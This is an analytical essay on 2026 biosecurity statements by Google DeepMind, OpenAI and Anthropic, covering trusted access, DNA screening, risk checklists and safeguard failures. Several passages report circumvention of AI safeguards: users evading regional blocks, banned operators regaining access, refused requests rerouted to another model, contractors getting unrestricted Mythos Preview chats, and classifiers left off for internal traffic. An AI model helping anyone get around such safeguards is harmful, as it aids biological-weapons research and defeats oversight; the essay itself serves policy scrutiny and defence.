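Anthropic could gather better evidence by recruiting teams like those it describes in CB-2, with recent PhDs and ample money, and assigning them a demanding but harmless project. Half of the teams would have the model without safeguards, and independent specialists would judge whether those teams still needed a specialist's help. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, but it would address the threshold's actual criterion.

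## Reading the statements on biology from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a statement on biology between June and September 2026. OpenAI set out a plan for biodefence, Google DeepMind announced a programme of partnerships, and Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. None of the statements contains a test score, so a model's system card is a better first source on how capable it is. The statements are more useful for learning who a company will let use its models' biological capabilities and, in Anthropic's case, what people have already tried to do with them.

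### Google DeepMind's partnerships

Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) is a short post written with Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery company. Bioresilience here means society's ability to cope with natural or deliberate outbreaks. The main news is that the two companies have advanced more than 15 partnerships in 12 months with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups. Trusted partners get access to Google's models and to its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

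Most of DeepMind's examples concern detecting and responding to outbreaks. Its AlphaEvolve agent can improve the algorithms that analyse genetic material from a sample, which makes disease surveillance cheaper. Isomorphic Labs has set up a unit to design treatments quickly when a new disease appears. On misuse, DeepMind lists a four-step process of threat modelling, evaluations, mitigations and monitoring. It gives no evaluation results or thresholds. It refers to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds but doesn't report results either.

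In an interview the same day, Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, gave the clearest statement about the danger from Gemini. She said the company's evaluations showed that Gemini had not yet reached the critical capability level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*. She added that Google would not launch a model reaching that level without appropriate mitigations.

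King's first remark is a finding and her second is an if-then commitment, so they are more useful to a reader than anything in the post, but they have limits. She spoke in July, before Google released Gemini 4 Argon, and a reader needs that model's own report for a current finding. Because she referred to the critical level, a model could by then have reached Google's lower tracked level. Google also decides which mitigations are appropriate.

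The post links to a longer update, which AI News (2026) summarised. In the update, DeepMind explains that it works out who is most likely to attempt misuse and what currently stops them, then uses expert red-teaming and randomised trials to judge whether Gemini could help them overcome those obstacles. This is a sensible design, but the AI News summary includes no results from the trials.

In the longer update, Isomorphic Labs also pledged $7 million to a programme for infectious disease research in Asia, and DeepMind said it would add more protein structures to a public database during 2026. Outsiders could check these two promises fairly easily, and more easily than the companies' others, but neither limits what Google may do with Gemini. DeepMind also plans to widen its partnerships over six to twelve months, with more attention to threat intelligence, tests for agents and defences against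 jailbreaks.

DeepMind has been more direct in the past. Its *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) concluded that AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, brought no material uplift in risk over other available tools. This baseline has the same weakness as Amazon's and Meta's, because it shifts as other tools improve. But the post named both the model and the baseline, which gave critics a definite claim to dispute. A specialised tool is easier to assess than Gemini, which may explain some of the difference, but not why the 2026 post gives no conclusion at all.

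### OpenAI's action plan

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) is longer and sounds firmer. It makes five commitments: to strengthen biological resilience, expand trusted access, develop safeguards and evaluations, work with institutions that can use the tools, and build and share evidence. It then lists five "actions", which cover access, medical countermeasures (such as vaccines and treatments), early warning, preparedness, and measurement.

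None of the commitments has a deadline, a budget or a measure of success. OpenAI writes that others should judge its work by outcomes such as stronger institutions, earlier warning and a better-prepared world. These aims are worthwhile, but they depend on thousands of organisations, so they can't be used to tell whether OpenAI has kept its commitments. A promise to approve 50 laboratories by the end of 2027, for example, would be much easier to check.

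OpenAI had already launched the two main programmes in the plan. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology, drug discovery and medicine. In May it announced Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted developers access to the model for work on pandemic preparedness. The plan also mentions a separate route for governments.

OpenAI's plan reports only one finding about the company's own models, in half a sentence. Its evaluations show that advanced models "can meaningfully assist biology workflows", and OpenAI expects these capabilities to spread. That description fits a model that helps a vaccine laboratory as well as one that helps an attacker. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in biology eleven months before the plan, when it launched ChatGPT agent. The plan mentions the Preparedness Framework twice but omits this, so someone who read only the plan would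 not know that OpenAI had already switched to its stronger safeguards.

OpenAI also promises only to share "high-level findings" that are useful to the field and do not create information hazards. Since OpenAI decides whether a finding meets both conditions, a vague annual summary could satisfy this promise. To its credit, the company has disclosed much more than that, as it did in its system card for Astra three months after the plan, but the plan would allow it to stop.

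### How much of each text is a commitment

The table sorts the sentences of the DeepMind post and the OpenAI plan into the five classes of commitment. It includes footnotes but leaves out headings and OpenAI's closing description of itself. A sentence with "will" counts as a duty only if an outsider could notice OpenAI failing to do what it describes. Sentences in which OpenAI will "support", "help" or "prioritize" something count as goals. The last row is for background and argument.

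| Class | DeepMind, 24 sentences | OpenAI, 102 sentences | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional duty | 0 | 7 | OpenAI: "We will build trusted-access pathways" |
| If-then commitment | 0 | 2 | OpenAI: "will share high-level findings and methods publicly", if useful and safe |
| Stated goal | 2 | 23 | DeepMind: "to prevent threat actors from misusing our models" |
| Description of present practice | 11 | 15 | DeepMind: "we follow a four-step safety process" |
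| Recommendation to others | 1 | 12 | DeepMind: "society must harness AI's advancing capabilities" |
| None of these | 10 | 43 | OpenAI: "Biology is physical" |

Another reader would probably classify a few sentences differently. For example, OpenAI's promise to "work with" public-health agencies counts here as a goal, but someone else might call it a duty. The main result would not change even if all 23 of OpenAI's goals counted as duties, because none of them has a date or a number.

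DeepMind's post contains no binding sentences, and nearly half of it describes what the company already does. In OpenAI's plan, nine of the 102 sentences bind the company. Seven of these state duties and two are if-then commitments. Five of the duties are promises to make biological capabilities available to trusted users, so OpenAI's firmest language is about giving access. The if-then commitments both concern publication and don't depend on what a model can do. Neither company commits in these texts to hold back a capability if a model turns out to be dangerous.

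The remaining two duties concern evidence. The first is to carry out evaluations and pilot projects, and the second is to "continue supporting" independent evaluations and access for outside biosecurity organisations and government AI institutes. The second is the most useful promise in the plan for someone judging risk, because people would notice if reports such as SecureBio's stopped appearing.

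A low count is not a fault in itself, because Google's and OpenAI's frameworks still apply and a company has no duty to repeat them in every post. Quoting a biology statement as if it added to those frameworks would be a mistake.

### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, with one chapter on biology. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared such evidence from its own platform before. In all five cases, people got around the controls that block access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

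| Case | What the user was working on | What the safeguards did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for research that could make a virus more harmful | Blocked the requests | Later, editing of research documents |
| 2 | Planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Limited help, mostly clerical |
| 3 | A grant application on how certain viruses overcome immune defences | Did not block it | A complete draft in about an hour |
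| 4 | Designing molecules based on natural toxins, with medicines as the stated aim | Let most of it through | An atlas of toxins and a system for improving them |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Let most of it through | Design work and progress reports |

Anthropic withholds the countries and institutions. It says it also withholds the specific biological agents, but it names the virus or virus family in the first three cases, so the chapter discloses more than Anthropic's description of it suggests.

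Anthropic says it leaves out names because the users are working scientists and exposure could put them in danger. It does not claim that they intended harm, and it thinks a company cannot reliably work out a user's intent in such technical research. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Even a scientist's honest answer may therefore not reveal what the research is for.

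#### What Anthropic says about its own models

Anthropic writes that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance about its current models. In its decision of May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would help people with only basic scientific training to work on biological weapons, and it now has doubts about both groups.

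The chapter is also unusually explicit about the purpose of the biological classifier, which Anthropic built to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The work on toxins in the last two cases involved new compounds and trained researchers, so the classifier let most of it through "by design". None of the five cases involves a novice. Most companies wrote their lower thresholds with novices in mind, but Anthropic's own evidence suggests that the harder cases come from people who already have laboratories.

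Anthropic concludes from this that a classifier cannot separate good uses from bad ones when the two look the same and the user's intent is unknown. It thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is to restrict them to vetted users.

#### How much the cases prove

These reports describe what happened, including some things that reflect badly on the company, so they are better evidence than a statement of aims. For example, after Anthropic banned the accounts in the first case, the operator regained access within days. The operator's platform also sent another developer's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A company with strong safeguards can still fail to stop the work if a competitor's are weaker.

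Anthropic chose the five most notable cases it had found, so they cannot show how common such use is. The chapter's only figure on frequency comes from a search of 30 days of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not say how many of the 35 were worrying, or how many harmless requests from biologists its classifiers blocked in the same month, though disclosing these numbers would not help an attacker.

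The third case also needs a baseline. An hour is very fast for a grant application, but the chapter does not include how long the scientist would have taken alone or whether the draft was any good. If a competent researcher could have written it in a week, Claude saved the user a week, which is useful but a small part of a research programme that would take years.

Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for getting around its regional restrictions, so the bans are not evidence that it enforces its rules against biological misuse. A researcher in a permitted country who did the same work might still have an account. That may be the right outcome, since the work could lead to new painkillers.

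### Trusted access

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all now rely on trusted access as their safeguard for advanced biology. An organisation applies, the company checks its identity and intended use, and approved users get a model or tool that the public cannot use, or one that refuses less often. The company then monitors the accounts and can withdraw access. All three companies have such programmes and also monitor account behaviour in general, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

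| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Government teams, national laboratories, universities, companies and non-profits with suitable expertise and governance | "Trusted partners", with no published criteria in the post | A small number of trusted partners |
| What they get | GPT-Rosalind and later models for the life sciences | Google's latest models and agents | Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted |
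| Controls described | User controls, "appropriate monitoring", power to narrow or revoke access | General monitoring | Checks on accounts and institutions, and retention of data |

The entry on Anthropic's controls describes what the company considers necessary for any such programme. Retaining data matters because a company cannot investigate conversations it has not kept. In the first of Anthropic's cases, the platform used a service under which Anthropic stored no content.

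#### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI publishes the most about who can apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that academic, non-profit, government-affiliated and small to medium-sized teams are eligible for Rosalind Biodefense if their goals clearly benefit the public, and that OpenAI pays for their access. Early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines.

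OpenAI's plan bars approved users from using the models for dangerous gain-of-function research, as the US government defines it. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. This is one of the few precise rules in the plan, though it appears only in a footnote. Because the rule relies on the government's definition, a change in US policy could widen or narrow what users may do even if OpenAI's plan stays the same.

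The gap in refusals between GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra on OpenAI's tacit knowledge test is the best public measure of how much more help users get through trusted access. An approved biologist gets about 20 more answers per hundred questions of this kind. This is a large improvement for a legitimate user, and anyone who gets approved under false pretences benefits just as much.

The monitoring is harder to judge because OpenAI does not explain in the plan what "appropriate" monitoring involves, who reviews the activity or what would lead it to revoke access. For governments, it adds named users, data protection and expert review of scientific outputs. The number of approved users also matters, because checking an institution is much easier than checking everyone who works there. If OpenAI approved 100 organisations with 50 users each, 5,000 people would have a model that refuses less, and OpenAI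 might have looked closely at only 100 applications. A company could publish the number of approved organisations and users, and how often it has withdrawn access, without exposing anyone.

#### Google's "low-risk" releases

Axios reports that Google, under its safety framework, treats access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as "low-risk" restricted releases rather than public deployments. The label could affect which of Google's commitments apply. Google tests a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, and King's promise was about "launching" a model that was reaching the critical level. If giving a model to partners is not a launch, Google might be free to give them one it would not release to the public.

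It makes sense to treat the two differently because a few hundred vetted scientists are less likely to include an attacker than hundreds of millions of members of the public, which makes the same model less dangerous in their hands. But each of those scientists could also do more with it, because they have laboratories and are likely to combine Gemini with specialised biological software. DeepMind acknowledges that such combinations will increase what its models can do, according to AI News. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that they may create capabilities that testers would miss if they examined each system separately.

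Google should therefore say whether it runs all its tests before a restricted release, and whether testers use the tools that partners will have. Until it does, "low-risk" is Google's classification of the release, not a finding about the model.

#### Where trusted access falls short

Vetting works best against people with few resources. In a report summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, RAND concludes that well-resourced groups, such as states, may be able to get around access controls altogether. RAND recommends adding systems that detect suspicious patterns across several AI developers and suppliers of biological materials, because behaviour that looks ambiguous to one company may look alarming when several share information. This recommendation suits Anthropic's first case, in which the platform used more than one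 company's models.

Vetting by institution also has trouble with the cases that worry Anthropic most. The researcher in the second case worked in what Anthropic calls a "credible institutional context", so credentials would not have revealed a problem. In practice, the company would have had to turn the researcher down because of the country or the topic. Refusing on those grounds may be justified, but it is as much a political judgement as a scientific one, and no company has published how it makes such decisions.

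Restrictions on access also burden legitimate scientists. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds that some companies' policies are slowing public access to agents that use biological tools. A researcher at a national laboratory who applies for access has a good chance of getting it, but one at a little-known university may have a harder time, even if the work is harmless and useful.

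### Whether defenders should get the tools first

OpenAI makes the fullest argument for giving defenders early access. It says that advanced models already help with biology, and that other developers, including less responsible ones, will reach similar capabilities. It adds that defences take a long time to build because they need laboratories, factories and clinical systems as well as software. OpenAI therefore argues that public-interest institutions should start using the best models before anyone can use comparable ones for harm.

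DeepMind makes a similar argument. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, told The Irish Times that because so much of biology is dual-use, anyone who wants improvements in health has to accept some possibility of misuse.

This argument is convincing for natural outbreaks, because better vaccines would save lives even if nobody used AI to make a weapon. Its strength for deliberate attacks depends on how long the head start lasts. If defenders get a model a year before attackers have an equal one, a new algorithm for spotting outbreaks could be in use by then. A new vaccine might still be in clinical trials, whereas an attacker does not need a regulator's approval. OpenAI acknowledges the physical obstacles but does not estimate how long its head start will last or which defences could be ready in time.

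Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, told The Irish Times that he anticipates a moment of alarm about AI and biology like the one that Anthropic's Mythos caused in cybersecurity, and potentially a large-scale biological weapon incident within a year. This is one person's forecast, and the newspaper does not give his reasoning. If he is even partly right, many of the countermeasures that researchers began in 2026 will arrive too late.

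A separate objection is that defensive programmes can take the place of disclosure. Partnerships and free access are pleasant to announce, and a reader may conclude that the company has its risks under control without learning what its models can do. In its post, for example, DeepMind gives the number of partnerships but does not say how close Gemini is to a threshold.

If the announcement included one sentence naming the latest model, the level it had reached and the date of the assessment, the companies could reasonably reply that they publish test results elsewhere and that a general announcement is the wrong place for them. King gave most of that information to Axios in an interview, so it can hardly be an information hazard. The programmes may do a great deal of good, and this objection is no reason to end them, but a company that has disclosed only a programme should get no credit for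 disclosure.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also want better screening of synthetic DNA. Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which make DNA to order, already check orders against lists of known dangerous pathogens and toxins before shipping. AI News reports that DeepMind considers this method less dependable now that AI can help design new sequences.

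DeepMind has two ideas for improving the screening of DNA orders. The first is to adapt SynthID, its system for putting invisible marks in AI-generated images and text, so that DNA suppliers could recognise sequences that came from an AI model. This work is exploratory, and a mark can only help if the model's developer chose to add one. The second, which DeepMind calls an open technical challenge, is to predict from a sequence whether it would be harmful, even if it resembles nothing on a list.

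DeepMind also supports making screening mandatory in the United States through the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Congress had not passed when the company published its update in July 2026. OpenAI says in its plan that improving screening is important but does not name a bill. Two organisations in its Rosalind Biodefense programme, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, are using GPT-Rosalind for DNA screening.

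Mandatory screening of DNA orders has an advantage over anything an AI company can do to its own model, because it would apply to every customer, whichever model they used, if any. The AI companies' support for screening is welcome, but it is a recommendation to others, not a safeguard on Gemini or GPT. DNA suppliers would do most of the work and pay for it, so an AI company gives up little by endorsing it.

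### Pledges to the UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the announcement, which lists what each company has pledged.

| Company | Pledge | How firm it is |
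|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense | A fixed amount |
| Anthropic | "Up to" £100 million in model credits, with trusted access and technical support | A maximum but no minimum |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations; it "will look to provide" trusted access to Gemini and specialised science models | A duty to collaborate and a goal on access |

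These pledges are much easier to check than the commitments in OpenAI's June plan because two of them specify amounts. But a credit lets the lab use the company's own product at a price the company sets, so £100 million in credits probably costs the company less than £100 million in cash. Anthropic could provide £20 million and still meet the wording. None of the pledges in the announcement has a deadline.

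If the companies pay in full, two thirds of the lab's £300 million will come from OpenAI and Anthropic. That would be a serious problem if the lab had to judge their models, but its first tasks are detection and medical countermeasures. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that testing models is the job of the UK's AI Security Institute, which received extra government money in the same announcement. If the lab starts to publish on the risks from particular models, readers should check how much it still depends on credits from the companies that make them.

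## Finding the risks a document leaves out

A company's thresholds, test results and announcements cover only the risks it chose to write about. Readers need their own list of risks to find the ones left out, because a long and careful account of one danger can distract from another. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's second risk report, which covers February to July 2026, is 186 pages long. Few people would notice a missing topic in a document of that length unless they were looking for it.

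### A checklist of twelve items

The checklist applies to all of a company's current documents together, since a company may reasonably describe its security in a framework and its test scores in a system card.

1. Type of actor: could novices, trained scientists, well-funded groups or an AI system acting alone cause the harm?
2. Kind of help: does the model give information, solve problems in the laboratory or design something new?
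3. Agents with biological tools: what can the model do when it can run specialised software?
4. Specialised biology models: has the company assessed any models it has built for work on proteins or DNA?
5. Released or stolen weights: what could someone do with a copy of the model, and how likely is a theft?
6. Internal use: which safeguards apply to staff and contractors before release?
7. Hostile vetted users: what if someone with trusted access means harm?
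8. Safeguard failures: how often do safeguards miss something, or not run at all?
9. Withheld results: does the company tell readers what it has left out, and why?
10. Severity: how much damage does the company think an attack could do?
11. Remaining risk: how likely is serious harm with the safeguards in place?
12. Accepted risk: how much risk is the company willing to impose?

An item is "measured" if the company has published a figure or test result that bears directly on it, and "named" if the company covers it only in words. "Absent" is the hardest mark to justify because one overlooked page can disprove it. The table therefore uses "unconfirmed" for items that a reader should check in the company's latest documents. An asterisk means the mark is a judgement.

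| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of actor | Measured*: planning trials | Named*: novices at High, experts at Critical | Named: "low to medium resourced actors" | Named: "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors" | Unconfirmed |
| Kind of help | Measured: planning, protein design | Measured: laboratory problems, predicting experiments | Named: "reference scenarios" | Named: scenarios in outline | Named: five critical steps |
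| Agents with biological tools | Measured*: agents attempt virology tasks | Measured: rebuilding biological models from papers | Named: expects combinations to add capability | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Specialised biology models | Unconfirmed | Measured: GPT-Rosalind-6's scores and refusals | Named*: 2024 conclusion on AlphaFold 3 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Released or stolen weights | Named*: ASL-3 security | Named*: security controls at High | Named: security provisions | Named: security provisions | Named: security provisions |
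| Internal use | Unconfirmed: 30-day duty omits biology | Named: safeguards during development at Critical | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Hostile vetted users | Named*: vetting, and one incident | Named: power to revoke access | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Safeguard failures | Measured: classifier gap, jailbreak tests | Measured: refusal rates | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Named: target below 1 answer in 20 |
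| Withheld results | Named: discloses each redaction | Named: withheld experts' findings | Unconfirmed | Named: withholds scenario details | Unconfirmed |
| Severity | Measured*: at least ten times COVID-19 | Named*: thousands of deaths count as severe | Named: "severe" | Named: catastrophic outcomes | Named*: minimum deaths and damage |
| Remaining risk | Named*: low but not negligible | Named: "sufficiently minimize" | Named: staff estimate it | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
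| Accepted risk | Named: benefits must justify it | Named: "sufficiently minimize" | Named: staff decide what is acceptable | Named: no release with significant uplift | Named*: below 1 answer in 20 |

The Anthropic marks are based on its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its system cards, an October update to its roadmap, and thezvi's account of its August risk report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The OpenAI marks are based on its April 2025 framework, the system cards for its two Astra models and its trusted access programme. The Google marks are based on version 3.1 of its framework, its 2026 statements on biology and its 2024 post on AlphaFold 3. The Meta and xAI marks are based on METR's December 2025 overview and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of frameworks, so newer documents could change them.

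All nine "measured" marks belong to Anthropic and OpenAI. Google may be closer to them than the marks show, because results in its report on Gemini 4 Argon could turn some of its marks into "measured". No company has a "measured" mark for stolen weights, internal use, hostile vetted users, remaining risk or accepted risk.

Several of the marks with an asterisk could reasonably go the other way. Anthropic has run trials with people, but it is unsure how much its models help trained biologists, so its mark for type of actor covers only part of the item. OpenAI's figure of thousands of deaths defines which harms count as severe but does not estimate what an attacker could do with its models, so its mark for severity is only "named". Both companies have tested models without safeguards, which gives some idea of what someone who stole a model could do with it, but not of how likely a theft is.

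A document can leave out a risk because the company's rules about scope exclude it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic, irreparable and "net new". Depending on how Meta interprets "net new", a model that made an existing danger much more common might fall outside the analysis.

A single mark is also too coarse to show which kinds of help a document covers. Steph Guerra (2026), a biosecurity researcher at RAND, distinguishes between AI that lowers the barriers to acquiring a biological weapon, AI that helps someone get past controls on materials, and AI that helps design something not found in nature. OpenAI's four tests for its High threshold concern laboratory work, so good results on them would not rule out the last two kinds of help. OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold and SecureBio's outside tests partly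 cover those.

### Agents connected to biological tools

A biological tool here means an AI model or program that works on biological data, for example by predicting the shape of a protein or suggesting changes to a DNA sequence. These tools are often hard to use because the user has to choose the right one, prepare the input, run it from a command line and interpret technical output. An agent built on a general model can do much of this work.

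Suppose someone wants an enzyme that removes grass stains in cold water. A general model can explain how enzymes work but may be bad at designing one. A protein tool can propose designs, but only a specialist can run it. Once an agent can run the tool, people without that expertise can get designs too. The company that tests the general model misses this risk when it concludes that the model cannot design enzymes, and the tool's developer misses it when it concludes that only a few specialists could misuse the tool.

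The Frontier Model Forum described this problem in July 2026. It expects the combination to let people with little training use advanced tools and experts attempt designs that would otherwise be impractical. The Forum also considers AI systems that carry out parts of the work with little human involvement. Among the companies' biological thresholds, only OpenAI's Critical level plainly covers a system that needs no human.

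There is little evidence on how large the effect is. The Forum cites a June 2026 RAND assessment, which found that agents could already do initial tasks in choosing and operating biological tools. Completing a whole project is much harder. The Forum's brief draws on conversations with experts and does not estimate how much more dangerous the combination is, so it is a good reason to test for the risk but does not prove that the risk is large.

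Testing a general model and a tool separately cannot show what they can do together. Suppose students complete a harmless design task 10% of the time with the tool alone, 15% with the model alone and 60% with an agent that can run the tool. Only a test of the combination would reveal the 60% rate. But a company cannot test every combination, because 20 tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A useful system card would therefore list the tools that testers connected, give their reasons for choosing them, and report how far the agent got without help.

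The Forum recommends testing whether a model can rebuild a restricted tool from published papers, because if it can, limiting access to the original offers less protection. SecureBio ran similar tests of whether Astra could reproduce biological models, and these address this risk more directly than another set of written questions would.

Existing safeguards may not work well for agents either. The Forum cites experimental work by RAND suggesting that protections built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. Monitoring also has to change, since signs of misuse may be spread across code, data and several tools instead of appearing in one message. If a company reports only how well its classifiers judge single chat messages, readers do not know how well it can monitor an agent.

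The brief does not require the Forum's members to run any of these tests. Companies with trusted access programmes should at least publish tests of the combinations their partners are likely to use.

### Specialised biology models

Developers of specialised biology models often publish little about misuse. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) contains between 10 and 20 examples drawn from public statements, journal articles and developers' practices. It includes only developers who had published something, so it cannot be used to estimate how many had published nothing.

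The repository is still a good source of questions because it sorts what each developer did into separate actions, such as acknowledging that a tool is dual-use, consulting experts, filtering the training data, testing for dangerous uses and publishing the results. Shiying. H and ptnhean give the example of AlphaFold 3, whose developers acknowledged the risk, consulted experts and the wider community, and ran evaluations. Publishing the tests or their results is a separate category, and it is not listed for AlphaFold 3. A reader may therefore know that DeepMind tested the model without being able to check the company's conclusion.

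A specialised model also has fewer possible safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) compares what developers can do for language models and for biological tools:

| Safeguard | Language models | Biological tools |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous knowledge, for example by filtering training data | Common | Increasingly common |
| Training the model to refuse | Common | Only a theory so far |
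| Detecting and blocking dangerous use | Common | Only a theory so far |
| Controlling who has access | Widely used | Widely used |

One reason, according to the Forum, is that developers find it hard to define a dangerous output for a biological tool. An expert can recognise harmful instructions in a chatbot's answer, but a protein model may produce a structure or sequence whose effects nobody can be sure of without an experiment.

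This leaves developers mostly with data filtering and access controls. A model trained on filtered data may still use harmless material to infer some of what was removed, and access controls stop working once the developer publishes the weights.

Safety frameworks may not cover the risks a document leaves out, because companies wrote them mainly for general-purpose models. Google's framework requires it to test a new "frontier" model before release, so readers should check whether Google counts its specialised science models as frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 is an easier case because it has the same weights as Astra, so tests of Astra's underlying ability also apply to it.

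A company that assesses only its chatbot could miss a specialised model of its own that is better at biological design. According to RAND's podcast, scientists showed in 2026 that AI models could design entirely new viruses. Those viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the result does not mean that a novice could repeat the work. For each specialised model, readers should look for what data the developer left out, who can use the model, whether its weights are public, and at least one test result with a baseline.

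### How often safeguards fail

Companies usually describe a safeguard as though it were always running. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. thezvi explains that the traffic carried an "internal use" flag.

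A gap like this can matter more than the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests it screens but does not run on a tenth of the traffic. If dangerous requests are spread evenly, it catches 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, of them, so the share that gets through rises from 1% to 11%. The contractors were probably less dangerous than the general public, and Anthropic still rates the risk from known weapons as low. According to rud.is, however, Anthropic judged that risk to be worse after finding the gap.

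Anthropic published its previous risk report in February 2026, while its safeguards were off for thousands of people. The report's contents list includes headings on risk mitigations and evidence about jailbreaks, so the company had examined its safeguards without noticing the gap. A document that reports no failures may therefore only mean that the company has not found any. It is more reassuring if the company describes how it checks that its safeguards are running.

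In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological classifiers had matched or beaten the best human submission to its bug bounties in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions on each of three classifier generations. The system needed one or two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. This is good evidence that Anthropic has improved its testing, but it doesn't show how often the classifiers fail. Bounty hunters also may not be the strongest attackers, since according to thezvi, the UK's AI Security Institute did much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

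Vetting can fail as well. Under its 2024 plan for exempting partners from some safeguards, Anthropic would judge how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their work is, but both can change after approval. A small number of contractors later found a way to hold unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview. According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed the logs and thought the risk was low. The incident is a reason for readers to ask what happens after approval, though one case can't show how often vetted people misuse their access.

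### How much risk remains, and how much the company accepts

thezvi's account of the August report includes something rare, which is a set of probabilities for a biological catastrophe. Anthropic considers well-resourced groups that might develop a novel weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. It breaks the danger into three steps:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A given group makes a serious attempt | 1% | 10% |
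| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three, for one group | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |

The last row is the product of the steps. Anthropic's range for all groups together is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which fits the table if there are about ten groups. thezvi thinks even the high estimates are too low, because states have often pursued such weapons and pathogens have escaped by accident.

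His objection shows why the numbers are useful. If each of ten groups had a 50% chance of making an attempt, and the other high estimates were right, the total would be about 10% per decade. A reader who disagrees with Anthropic can see how much the disagreement matters, which would be impossible with only the word "low".

The numbers still do not show how much of the risk comes from Claude. thezvi points out that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, so readers need estimates both with and without the model. Anthropic also gives its overall rating for biological risk, low but not negligible, in words rather than as a number.

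Companies are even less exact about how much risk they accept. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the "acceptable level" of risk in Anthropic's original policy. The current test is whether the benefits justify the risks. Neither sets a ceiling. If Anthropic had set one at 1 in 10,000 per year, its high estimate of 1 in 50 per decade, or roughly 1 in 500 per year, would be about 20 times the ceiling. The company would then have to reduce the risk, defend a higher ceiling or explain why Claude was responsible for only a small part of the total.

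### Whether disclosure would help attackers

The main argument for leaving details out is that publishing them would create an information hazard. This is a good reason to omit some details, but it does not apply to most of the missing items on the checklist.

| Detail | Could it help an attacker? | What the company could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory methods | Yes | The kind of task and the overall result |
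| Dangerous ideas that testers got from a model | Yes | How many testers took part, for how long, and how they judged the answers |
| A weakness the company has not fixed | Yes | Its length and scale, after the repair |
| Exact test questions | Some could | The number of questions, the subject and the human baseline |
| Sample sizes | No | All of them |
| Rules for reaching a verdict | Very little | The score or finding that would change the verdict |
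| Accepted risk | No | A provisional ceiling |

Test questions can be worth withholding even when they are harmless, because a developer might train its next model on them and make the scores meaningless. Whether to publish overall failure rates is harder to decide, because an attacker might use them to choose the company with the weakest safeguards, though the attacker could also learn a good deal by trying several models. SecureBio already publishes how often models from ten developers refuse its prompts. A company could reasonably delay publishing a failure rate until it had fixed the problem, but should not withhold the rate indefinitely.

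Anthropic's own disclosures weaken the case for withholding information about risks. The company published its estimates of the probability of an attack and, after closing the classifier gap, reported how large the gap was and how long it had lasted. These disclosures help readers judge the company without explaining how to make a weapon.

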